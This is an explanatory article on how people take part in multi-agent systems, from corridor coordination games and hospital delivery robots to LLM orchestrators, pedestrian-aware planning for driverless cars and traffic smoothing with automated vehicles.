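# People in multi-agent systems: passive participation, human oversight and human-agent teams

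## Agents, coordination and the place of people among them

A multi-agent system is a group of autonomous decision-makers that act in a shared environment, where each one's actions affect the outcomes for the others. The term comes from computer science, where the decision-makers are usually robots, vehicles or programs. Most of these systems operate around people. Delivery robots share corridors with office staff, driverless cars share roads with cyclists, and programs built on language models work for people who may want to check or redirect them. Researchers in robotics, AI and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) therefore study how people fit in, whether as people the machines must allow for, as supervisors or as members of the team.

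In the traditional model that Gal and Grosz (2022) describe in *Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent repeatedly acts, observes how the world changes, revises its beliefs and decides what to do next. It is autonomous to the extent that it repeats this cycle without a person choosing each step. An agent need not be a computer. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications*, count people, robots, satellites, language models and even a single finger of a robot hand as possible agents, provided they decide independently and interact.

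A fleet of service robots is a simple multi-agent system. Several roam the computer science building at the University of Texas at Austin, and each has to find its way past whoever else is in the hallway (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019, *Unclogging Our Arteries*). Driverless cars on one street form another such system. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) discusses a video of two Waymo robotaxis that meet at a narrow passage. Each tries to let the other through, so neither moves. The same caution works very well with human drivers, who take the gap.

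The newest kind is the LLM agent, a program in which a large language model (LLM) plans and takes actions through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many systems of LLM agents have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. To compare five suppliers for a user, for example, the orchestrator can give each supplier to a separate worker agent, read the results and write the comparison. It also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop, according to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in such systems. Some orchestrators only coordinate, such as the one in *AOrchestra* (2026), which has two tools, one to delegate and one to finish, and never acts on the environment itself. The workers wait until the orchestrator calls on them. Central orchestration gives people one overall plan to read and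 correct, so *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) recommends it where people are to have a say.

### Dependencies and rewards

All these systems need coordination, which Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define as "managing dependencies between activities". The five workers above can research their suppliers without coordinating, but whoever writes the comparison has to wait for all five. In Malone and Crowston's example, three people in a workshop need the same machine. They can use it in order of arrival, keep to fixed time slots, let a manager choose or bid for it. The definition also covers rivals, since people with conflicting interests still have dependencies to manage.

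Suppose there are $n$ agents. Agent $i$ observes something about the situation and picks an action $a_i$. Its policy is the rule that determines the action from the observation. The agent then receives a reward $r_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, a number that measures how good the outcome was for it. In a longer task, the agents repeat this many times and the rewards add up. Agent $i$ controls only $a_i$, but its reward depends on all $n$ actions.

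An agent that ignores other agents' choices can fail badly. Gal and Grosz note that early models treated other agents as part of the environment. In the simulations in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (2025), nearly every group of robots got through the corridor when each robot took into account the choices of at least some of the others. When every robot treated the rest as static obstacles, they deadlocked and success fell to 0%.

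Agents have a common interest if their rewards $r_i$ are equal whatever anyone does. If the rewards differ without being directly opposed, the interest is mixed. Games like chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, are a separate case. Wanting the same prize is easily mistaken for a common interest, but if only one of two agents can win it, their rewards differ whenever either wins. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) points out that even teammates in sport, who all want to win the match, may each care who scores the winning point. The owner of a robot fleet can give every robot exactly the same goal, but two people hardly ever have identical goals.

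### Two walkers in a corridor

Common interest does not make coordination easy, as anyone knows who has met a stranger head-on in a corridor. Each walker must step to his or her own left or right. If both step right, they pass. If both step left, they pass as well. If one steps right and the other left, they end up face to face again, against the same wall. Give each walker 1 for passing and 0 for getting stuck:

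| | Walker 2 steps left | Walker 2 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Walker 1 steps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Walker 1 steps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two walkers' rewards are equal in every cell, so this is a game of pure common interest. "Both left" and "both right" are each an equilibrium, meaning that neither walker gains by switching alone. Both equilibria give the same reward, so nothing in the table favours either one.

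Suppose walker 1 thinks walker 2 will step right with probability $p$. Then stepping right lets them pass with probability $p$ and stepping left with probability $1 - p$, so right is better exactly when $p$ is more than one half. Walker 1's best action depends entirely on a guess about walker 2, who is guessing too. If both toss a coin, they get stuck half the time, however much they want to pass.

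Conventions help agents coordinate. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of them in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarizes the core of his account by calling conventions "arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the account with driving on the right in the United States, where everyone could just as well have settled on the left.

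Walkers seem to have conventions of this sort, though looser ones. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009), Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues had forty people walk up and down a corridor 1.75 metres wide in a Bordeaux hospital. Walkers had a slight preference for passing on the right when someone stood still in the middle, and a much stronger one when two people walked towards each other. Moussaïd and colleagues suggest that the preference reinforces itself, and the arithmetic above shows how. Once slightly more than half of the people one meets go right, going right works better, so more people learn to do it. Which side gets ahead first is a matter of chance, and different places can end up with different habits. Pedestrians reportedly keep right in continental Europe and left in Japan and Korea (*Collective Information Processing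 and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds*, 2010).

People do not always step to the right. In *Go left or right?* (2019), an experiment in which people standing on a circle all crossed to the opposite point, 68.75% of the detours went to the right. Two strangers who each stepped right with that probability, independently of each other, would pass cleanly only about 57% of the time ($0.6875^2 + 0.3125^2$). Individual preferences were not all fixed either, because some people changed sides when it got crowded. Real walkers do pay attention to each other, as Hart and colleagues found when two experimenters walked straight at passers-by in a busy student building. When the experimenter looked the way she meant to go, 13 of 43 encounters ended in a bump, a brush or a last-second shift, compared with 36 of 73 when she looked the opposite way.

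AI agents that have learned different conventions can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the two trained copies failed in 31 of 40. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a more capable one with the same training would still pull over to the side it had learned.

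A shared rule can make coordination fail when agents need to act differently. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two robots that start in the same place, with a charging bay on either side that holds only one robot. If both follow the rule "go right", they are certain to fail. Like the two Waymo cars, they have to choose differently, but because they are identical they may have no way to decide which does what.

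### What sets a person apart

The notation still holds if a person replaces walker 2, because the person also observes, acts, and ends up better or worse off. But a designer can specify little of what the symbols stand for when they describe a person.

Whoever runs a fleet of robots can change the policy of all of them at once, for example to make them keep right, but nobody can do this to the people in the building. In a study by Hart and colleagues, the robot always moved to its own left, while North Americans usually keep right, and it turned too late for anyone to dodge. In preliminary tests it came into conflict with the pedestrian every time. The researchers had chosen the left on purpose, so that a clean pass would show that the person had understood the robot's signal. All 11 people who saw a blinking turn signal came into conflict with the robot, although the signal was clear to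 its designers. When a face on a screen turned towards the robot's intended lane instead, there were conflicts in 8 cases out of 16. These are small numbers, and each person met the robot only once, but half is still a lot of failures for a signal that people use with each other all day.

Nobody writes an LLM agent's policy line by line either, so this contrast is weaker than it used to be. Hayler and colleagues had models play a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp to tell Bob which it is. They have no agreed meaning for the lamp. A right guess by Bob earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10, but Alice can also give up 5 to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro lit the lamp for a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each called its own reading the usual or natural one. This is the same problem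 the pedestrians have in the corridor, but Hayler and colleagues could change the models' instructions. When they added a few lines to the prompt telling the models to avoid arbitrary conventions, GPT-5.2 and another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, removed the wall every time.

The rewards are no easier to determine. Malone and Crowston observe that a programmer sets a program's incentives, whereas people's motives and emotions are often extremely complex, and understanding them is a large part of coordinating with people. In an example from Gal and Grosz, a driver-assistance system detects a traffic jam ahead. Whether the driver wants to be told depends on whether they still plan to stop at the pharmacy, and the system may not have that information. People also do not always have a fixed reward to discover, and they often do not choose as a utility-maximiser would. In negotiation experiments that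 Gal and Grosz describe, altruism and selfishness affected which offers people accepted, and software that took those traits into account outperformed software that followed standard game theory.

A robot observes whatever its sensors deliver, but a person's attention is limited to what they notice and have time to think about. An agent that tells its human partner everything can therefore leave that partner knowing less, because each needless alert or question takes some effort to deal with. Gal and Grosz describe one way to reduce this effort, in which the agent reasons only about the person's actions that affect its own, and interrupts only when the interruption concerns one of them.

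Finally, people's behaviour changes with how they feel about their partner. One study that Gal and Grosz cite found that people in negotiations trusted computer agents as much as they trusted other people, yet treated them less fairly. An update that makes a system's predictions better on average can also lower trust among users for whom the old predictions were right. In the notation, the person's policy depends on the whole history of their interactions with the machine, including updates intended as improvements.

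How much all this matters depends on the person's role in the system. Sun and colleagues describe humans as agents "with incentives and emotions" and distinguish passive participation, in which the machines only take a person's behaviour into account, from proactive participation, in which the person deliberately takes part in the decisions.

### From supervisory control to orchestrators

The oldest research on people and autonomous machines studied one person working with one machine. In the 1960s the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied how to operate a distant robot arm, such as one on the Moon. Signals take more than two seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so an operator who steers the arm directly has to move it a little, wait, and move it again. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which the person sets goals, watches, and steps in when needed,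 while the machine handles the details on the spot.

By the late 1980s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence were studying how to split a problem among many interacting programs and combine the results. In the 1990s some of them turned to teamwork. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed a theory of joint intentions, in which a team member who finds that the goal is out of reach must tell the others. Barbara Grosz, with Candace Sidner and later Sarit Kraus, developed SharedPlans, a theory of what partners must intend and believe in order to act together. Gal and Grosz conclude from that period that designers have to build the ability to collaborate into an agent from the start, because they cannot add it later.

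Cheaper robots then created the opposite problem of one person having to control a whole swarm. Researchers in human-swarm interaction have tried steering groups of robots by screen, gesture, touch, voice, eye movement and, in some cases, brain signals. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot did something unexpected, and the system detected the observer's brain response to the error and turned it into a correction without any command from the person.

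Frameworks such as AutoGen, MetaGPT and CrewAI let developers set up teams of LLM agents that anyone can instruct in ordinary language. Since 2025 researchers have also begun to train such teams with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) names Kimi PARL as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator as of May 2026. Most of the methods it covers assign credit for a joint result to individual agents or roles, and few assign credit to the orchestrator's own decisions. Yet the orchestrator now does much of the human supervisor's old job, setting subgoals, monitoring the workers and intervening. The person who wanted the work done often deals only with the orchestrator.

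## Passive and proactive participation

It is not obvious whether someone who deals only with an orchestrator takes part in the system or just waits for its results. Sun and colleagues' distinction between passive and proactive participation should settle this. Their example of passive participation is mixed traffic, where pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, human drivers and self-driving vehicles share a road, follow different coordination rules and allow for one another. Their examples of proactive participation are supervisory control and teleoperation, in which a person steers a machine from a distance.

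Sun and colleagues call passive participation "human-MAS interaction" (MAS stands for multi-agent system) and proactive participation "human-MAS teaming". Most authors use "interaction" for both. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, research on people who command groups of robots is usually called human-swarm interaction, although it counts as teaming by their definition. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) uses "human-swarm teaming" and "human-swarm interaction" interchangeably. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) uses both terms, depending on whether the emphasis is on the exchange or the teamwork. Readers therefore cannot tell from "interaction" in a title whether the people in the study were steering the robots or avoiding them, so "passive" and "proactive" are safer terms.

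### Three questions in one distinction

To call someone a proactive participant is to answer three separate questions at once:

- **Awareness:** does the person know of the agents?
- **Common task:** does the person intend to do something together with them?
- **Channel:** is there a way for the person's intent to enter the agents' decisions?

A pedestrian has no common task with the cars and no channel into their software, while a fleet supervisor has both. A common task requires more than a common goal, because the person must intend their own actions as a contribution to something the agents are also working on. Sun and colleagues write that road users share "some common goals", such as keeping everyone safe and moving. Two strangers in a corridor have a common goal in that sense, since both want to get past, but they have not agreed to do anything together.

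A person has a channel if the system can register something they do as an expression of what they want, such as a button press, a spoken command or a hand signal. If a robot goes round a woman standing in a corridor, it is responding to her position and not her wishes, so this alone does not give her a channel. The channel can be indirect. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, operators could swipe on a tablet to guide nearby robots, or mark squares of the map for the swarm to avoid.

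Some channels work without any deliberate act. One example of teaming that Sun and colleagues give is an experiment in which an observer's brain response to a robot's mistake corrected the robot. The observer's judgement reached the robot, but she did nothing proactive in the ordinary sense.

### A hospital with twelve robots

In a hypothetical hospital, twelve delivery robots carry meals, linen, samples and medicines between wards. A program assigns each delivery to a robot, and the robots find their own routes. Four people deal with the robots on an ordinary afternoon.

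A visitor on her way to see her father meets a robot in the corridor. A pharmacist has to approve every delivery of controlled drugs, such as morphine, before a robot can leave with it. A dispatcher watches all twelve robots on a screen and can pause them, reroute them or change their priorities. A nurse trades tasks with the robots. When he is going to the laboratory anyway, he takes a robot's blood samples, and the robot fetches linen for him in return. The robots can also propose trades.

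| | Aware of the robots? | Common task with them? | Channel into their decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visitor** | Yes, once she sees one | No | No |
| **Pharmacist** | Usually | Yes, for controlled drugs | Yes or no to one delivery at a time |
| **Dispatcher** | Yes | Yes, for the whole fleet's work | Routes, priorities and stops for all twelve |
| **Nurse** | Yes | Yes, for his ward's deliveries | Offers and replies, in both directions |

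The visitor is passive, and the dispatcher and the nurse are proactive. The pharmacist is harder to classify. Suppose he approves drugs in the pharmacy's ordinary software, which does not show whether a porter or a robot will carry them. His approval still releases the robot, so the channel works as well as before. But he may not know that the hospital has robots, in which case he can hardly intend a common task with them. Calling him proactive would imply that he knowingly joined the system, while calling him passive would obscure the fact that the robot cannot leave without his approval.

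The table also does not distinguish the dispatcher from the nurse. Both get three yeses, although the dispatcher directs the work and the nurse does part of it himself. Whether directing agents is a form of teamwork depends on what makes a team, which the three questions do not settle.

### Cases that fit badly

A police officer directs traffic by hand at a junction where the lights have failed. She is aware of the cars and means to coordinate them, though she may not know which of them drive themselves. Whether she has a channel to a self-driving car depends on whether its software recognises hand signals. The same gesture can therefore make her a proactive participant for one car and a passive one for the next, which treats her as a pedestrian standing in the road. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind from September 2022, when a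 delivery robot hesitated at the police tape around a crime scene and then drove under it, although people on the street understood what the tape meant.

A player in an online team game who does not know that some of her teammates are bots lacks only awareness. She is trying to win with them, and her moves affect theirs. Calling her proactive is probably right for predicting the score, but it leaves out that she does not know about the bots. That may matter to her, and perhaps to how she plays, since people in negotiations have treated computer agents less fairly than other people. Researchers also create the opposite mistake on purpose. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden person controls some or all of what a robot does without the participants' knowledge (Dahiya, 2023, *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*).

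Software that schedules people is harder still to classify. Dahiya studies fleets of robots that cross a city, with a few remote operators who can help them. The operators have other duties, so a planning program picks each robot's route based on when an operator will be free and how long the robot may wait for one at each point. Another program decides which robots get an operator when several may run into trouble. The route planner allows for the operators' busy periods much as a driverless car allows for a cyclist. Minutes later, the same operator takes over a robot by remote control, which is a standard example of proactive participation. She has a say in how that robot moves but not in which robot she helps. "Passive" and "proactive" therefore describe a person's part in one decision better than they describe the person.

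People can do essential work even without a channel for influencing the system. In an experiment that Dahiya cites, a robot divides the pieces between two people building a tower. The people adjust to the robot's choices and may discuss them with each other, but nothing they do affects those choices.

Finally, a person may take part through his own agent. Suppose the visitor's father asks an assistant program on his phone for an earlier lunch, and it arranges a new time with the program that assigns the deliveries. He has changed a robot's route without knowing that a robot was involved, and software had to interpret his request. *Live Document*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes the simplest version of this arrangement, in which an intelligent interface between a person and a remote robot can monitor and categorise what the person does. The user of an orchestrator is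 in much the same position as the father. He shares a task with the orchestrator and can communicate with it, but whether his intent reaches the workers depends on how well the orchestrator has understood him.

### Classifying the system instead of the person

Another approach is to describe how the whole arrangement is built. A chapter of Dahiya's thesis comes from a survey that Dahiya wrote with Alexander Aroyo, Kerstin Dautenhahn and Stephen Smith, on systems with more than one person, more than one robot, or both. According to the University of Waterloo's *Exploring the World of Multi-Agent Human-Robot Systems*, the survey covers papers from 2015 to 2020 and sorts them by five attributes. Two of these, the means of communication and the method of robot control, matter less here than the other three:

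- **Team size** is the number of people and robots: one person with several robots, several people with one robot, or several of each.
- **Team composition** is homogeneous if the members are alike, and heterogeneous if they differ in hardware, abilities, roles or authority.
- **Interaction model** is one-to-one, one-to-many or many-to-many, depending on how many agents a single exchange connects.

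The dispatcher and her robots form a system of one person and several identical robots. When she reroutes a single robot, the interaction is one-to-one. When she tells the whole fleet to clear the second floor, it is one-to-many, and a program has to turn her order into twelve separate routes. Dahiya calls such a program a group command node. Counting all four people, the hospital is a system of several people in different roles and several robots.

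These attributes help a designer because they determine what kind of screen the dispatcher needs and how much the software has to translate. They do not show whether a person is taking part. A visitor who meets three robots at the lift and a dispatcher who commands three robots are classified the same way by size and composition. The word "team" is also loose here, since one of Dahiya's examples is a card game between two pairs, each made up of a person and a robot.

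Dahiya defines "interaction" equally broadly. Dahiya starts with the American Psychological Association's definition, which requires the parties to stimulate or respond to each other, but drops this requirement for robots and counts any flow of information that results from an agent's communication, action or presence. The visitor therefore interacts with a robot just by standing where it can detect her.

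Dahiya's interaction graph comes closer to capturing the three questions. Each agent is a point, and arrows show information flowing from one agent to another. A solid arrow marks direct interaction, in which the sender intends to communicate, and a dashed arrow marks indirect interaction, in which the receiver learns by observing. In the hospital, solid arrows run both ways between the nurse and a robot, and dashed arrows run both ways between the visitor and a robot, since she watches it and its sensors detect her. People have a channel roughly when a solid arrow runs from them to the agents. The graph only partly shows awareness, because the game player receives the bots' moves without knowing what they come from. It doesn't show whether there is a common task, because rivals can exchange as much information as partners do.

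An older scheme, by the researcher Scholtz, sorts people into the roles of supervisor, operator, teammate, bystander and mechanic. Hussein and Abbass (2018) apply it to robot swarms in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*. The visitor is a bystander, who does not interact explicitly with the robots but whose presence may change how they move. The dispatcher is a supervisor and the nurse a teammate. An operator controls the robots' individual movements, and Hussein and Abbass describe these robots as extensions of the person's body. Teleoperation is therefore an odd example of joint decision-making, because a robot under full manual control decides very little. *Live Document* adds the information consumer, who uses a robot's reports, for instance from reconnaissance, without controlling it.

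The pharmacist does not fit neatly into any of these roles. The roles are also not fixed. Hussein and Abbass note that a teammate who changes a mission's plan has switched to something closer to supervision.

### Who adapts to whom

Observers of robots in public places often find that passers-by adapt to the robots, although "passive" suggests the reverse. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth recorded six hours of video of cleaning robots in a large European airport. In one clip, three people are queuing at a café when a robot heads for the gap between the first and the second. The man in front steps forward and the two women behind him move back to let it through. The robot stops and wiggles. The second person widens the gap further, but the robot turns away and goes round the queue, so the third has to get out of its way. In another clip, a robot halts in front of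 some travellers and sets off again just as they walk round it, and a mother has to pull her child along to get past in time.

Brown and colleagues chose clips that bring out such troubles, and the robots moved without difficulty much of the time, so the video shows how these scenes arise but not how common they are. Pedestrians adjust to one another continuously, and each sidestep also signals the other person to adjust in turn. The people in the queue were aware of the robot and signaled to it in this way twice, but it could not take part in this exchange, and its movement did not change in response.

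*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) found a similar pattern on crowded city streets, where people "passively accommodated" delivery robots by making way for them. Other people take a more active part. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) points to research on the invisible human work of maintenance and supervision that such robots rely on. At the airport, cleaners sweep under the benches, where the robots cannot reach. When passengers from an arriving plane streamed into an area that a robot was sweeping, the cleaning supervisor had to drive the robot out by hand.

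Passers-by can also become proactive within a minute. Yu and colleagues built what looked like a delivery robot and had it stop on a university campus in front of a puddle with leaves in it. Two lenses flipped open on top. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help, and could answer by speaking. Researchers controlled the robot remotely in this Wizard of Oz experiment. In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped 29 times. They had arrived with no shared task in mind and took one on because they were curious about the lenses. Most told the robot that it was safe to go on, while a few cleared the leaves or pushed it forward.

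Such changes were rare, since the researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that roughly 13,000 people went past. Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot but moved on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone, mostly because it was someone else's property or because they thought it needed a professional. All 21 count as passive, but a clearer signal would probably have made a difference only to the nine who had not realised that the robot needed help.

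## Passive participation in mixed traffic

A delivery robot has to avoid passers-by who never chose to interact with it, and a driverless car has to do the same with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Engineers have three main ways to account for such people. A machine can predict where a person will go and keep clear. It can also plan its actions using a model of how the person will respond to them. Finally, a few machines can influence a whole stream of people, most of whom never notice, by changing how they behave around one another.

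### Predicting a person's path

The simplest way to predict a pedestrian's path is to assume that the person will keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. This works surprisingly well over a few seconds, because most people walk straight on. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2020), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that this rule outperformed neural networks on standard recordings of pedestrians.

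Crowds are harder to plan around. Suppose a robot plans four seconds ahead, and its estimate of each person's velocity may be off by up to half a metre per second in any direction. By then a person could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 2 metres, which covers 12.6 square metres. In a hall with one person for every five square metres, the circles add up to two and a half times the floor area, so hardly any spot is certain to be free, and a robot that moves only along a path certain to be free will stand still.

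Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve it, because a dense enough crowd leaves no free path even if every prediction is right. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, and a robot that predicts each person separately doesn't account for this.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), with 488 runs of a robot among the diners in a university cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people as cooperating to avoid collisions did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. A planner without this model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

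### Planning on a person's response

A planner that expects people to make room needs a model of when they will do so. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a general form of this in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Let $x^0$ be the current positions and speeds of a robot car and a human-driven car. Let $u_R$ be the robot's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and $u_H$ the human's. $R_R$ and $R_H$ are the total rewards of the robot and the human over that time. The robot then solves one optimisation inside another:

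$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(x^0, u_R)\big)$$

$$u_H^*(x^0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

The second line gives the human's best reply to each plan the robot might choose. The first line gives the plan that is best for the robot, given that reply.

The robot needs to know $R_H$, which cannot be observed directly. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They recorded people in a driving simulator and found which weights on features such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars best explained how those people drove.

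To make the problem solvable, they also assumed that the human sees the robot's plan for the next few moments and responds to it without trying to influence the robot. This avoids the endless guessing of the two walkers in the corridor. The robot carries out only the first step of its plan and then solves the problem again, so it can correct a wrong guess quickly.

The planner also has to work out how the human's reply changes when the robot changes its plan a little. At the human's best reply, a small change in $u_H$ brings no gain, so $\partial R_H / \partial u_H = 0$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $u_R$ gives

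$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H \, \partial u_R}.$$

With this the robot can improve its plan step by step, without solving the human's whole problem afresh for every small variation.

Merging onto a busy road shows what the nested form adds. Suppose the robot car gains 5 if it merges and the driver behind brakes, loses 100 if it merges and the driver doesn't brake, and gets 0 if it waits. If it predicts that the driver will continue at the same speed, it expects to lose 100 by merging, so it waits, possibly for a very long time. If it predicts how the driver will respond once it starts to merge, it concludes that the driver will almost certainly brake, since braking is much less bad for the driver than a crash, so it merges and gains 5.

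In the simulator, the robot cars found manoeuvres of this kind without anyone programming them. One cut in front of a human driver to slow them down. Another, at a junction, backed up slightly so that the human would go first. These results come from a small number of drivers, who faced no risk of a real crash.

The method depends on an accurate model of the driver. A driver who is looking at a phone does not brake. If the chance of that is $\varepsilon$, merging is worthwhile on average only when $100\varepsilon < 5(1-\varepsilon)$, so $\varepsilon$ must be less than about 4.8%. In a second paper from 2016, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh and colleagues had the robot car first edge towards the other lane and use the driver's reaction to judge whether the driver was paying attention. With or without this test, the car influences the behaviour of people who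 never agreed to its plans.

### The crossing game

Pedestrians can plan on the car's response too. Suppose a pedestrian gains $B$ by crossing now and loses $C$ if the car hits her, which happens with probability $p$ if she steps out. Crossing pays when

$$p \cdot C < (1-p) \cdot B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B + C}.$$

With $B = 1$ and $C = 1000$, she should cross only if $p$ is below $1/1001$, just under 0.1%. The same inequality applied to the merging car, with $B = 5$ and $C = 100$. Most human drivers would stop for her, but she has to be almost sure that this one will. If a car is known always to stop, $p$ is zero and she should cross however large $C$ is. The same is true for every other pedestrian, so on a busy street the car may wait a long time.

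The pedestrian's behaviour depends on whether she can recognise an automated car. Suppose that human drivers would hit her 1% of the time, that automated cars never would, and that she cannot tell them apart. If a share $q$ of the traffic is automated, her probability of being hit is $p = 0.01(1-q)$, which falls below $1/1001$ only when $q$ is just over 90%. A few automated cars that look like all the others would therefore hardly change her behaviour. Waymo's cars, however, carry conspicuous sensors, so a pedestrian could treat them differently as soon as they are on the road.

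Braking distance also limits the effect. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Someone who steps out closer than that is in danger even if the software is designed to yield to pedestrians.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats the crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but a collision is the worst outcome for both. Pedestrians often wait even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk, distracted or rude. An automated car is none of these, and its maker has a strong reason to avoid collisions, so pedestrians can step out "with impunity". Millard-Ball expects this to favour neighbourhoods built around walking, but also to slow automated cars in cities, making them less attractive to buy or ride in.

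*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a car and a pedestrian approaching the same spot step by step. At each step, either can slow down or keep going. If the only way to signal intent is to keep moving, the best strategy for both sides includes a small chance of a collision, and a car that never takes that chance always has to give way.

By the arithmetic above, a risk of one in a thousand would be enough to deter pedestrians, but no company could defend building that risk into its cars. A fine might also deter them. If someone who crosses unlawfully is fined $F$ with probability $d$, then even with $p = 0$ crossing is no longer worthwhile once $d \cdot F$ is larger than $B$. If the fine is fifty times the benefit of crossing, the authorities only need to catch just over 2% of offenders. Automated cars film their surroundings, which would make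 offenders easier to catch, though many people would object to taxis that report pedestrians to the police.

There is little field evidence on whether people behave this way. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and sent the apparently empty car past a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The 67 people in the study mostly dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. But the game predicts that people will exploit such a car only once they have learned that it always stops, and nobody in the study had time to learn this.

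Some people in San Francisco have learned that a driverless car will wait if they stand in its way. Press reports from 2024 describe two men who stood in front of a Waymo car and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car stayed where it was. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo had made its cars drive more assertively because very cautious cars were holding up traffic. These anecdotes fit the game-theoretic prediction that people will take advantage of cautious cars, as do laboratory games in which people take advantage of machines that cooperate, but they do not show how common such behaviour is.

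### Smoothing a stream of traffic

A single cautious car can also make the people behind it better off. Traffic jams can form with no accident, junction or narrowing of the road. One driver slows a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and a few cars further back someone has to stop. In *Traffic Jams without Bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) had 22 people try to drive at a steady speed round a 230-metre circle. Some cars soon stopped, and the jam travelled backwards round the circle.

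Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated this in Arizona for *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), using about twenty cars on a 260-metre ring. One car could control its own speed. They told the other drivers to drive as they would in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Once a wave had formed, they switched on the automated car's controller, which held a speed close to the average and let a gap open in front. When the next wave arrived, the gap absorbed it, so the car did not have to stop. The drivers behind now had a steady car to follow, and the wave died out.

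In the best run, fuel use fell by about 40% and throughput rose by about 14%. Throughput is the number of cars per kilometre times their average speed. The number of cars and the length of the ring were fixed, so the whole gain came from a rise of about 14% in average speed. Traffic moved faster because one of the twenty cars did not speed up to close gaps.

A closed ring makes the method look better than it would on a real motorway, though. The ring has a single lane, so nobody can overtake the steady car or cut into the gap in front of it, and no cars join or leave. On a motorway, a gap encourages drivers to cut in, much as a car that always stops encourages pedestrians to step out.

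A much larger test took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, companies and public agencies, put 100 cars with modified adaptive cruise control into the morning rush hour. Adaptive cruise control controls a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and drivers did the steering.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) described the system in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. A central program used live traffic data to choose target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile phone network. A second program on each car followed the target as far as the traffic immediately ahead allowed.

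*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the controllers was trained by reinforcement learning in simulations based on recorded I-24 traffic. The reward counted the fuel used by the human-driven cars behind as well as by the automated car, because a controller that saves only its own fuel may make the cars behind use more. It also penalised gaps that were unsafely small, or large enough to annoy drivers or encourage them to cut in. In simulations of the heaviest congestion, the controller cut fuel use across all vehicles by up to 20% with fewer than 5% of the cars automated.

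On the real road, overhead cameras tracked the traffic, and Lichtlé and colleagues estimated fuel use from the recorded speeds. Drivers close behind a controlled car appeared to use less fuel than drivers further back. The researchers estimated savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. Speeds and accelerations there also varied less, which is consistent with weaker waves.

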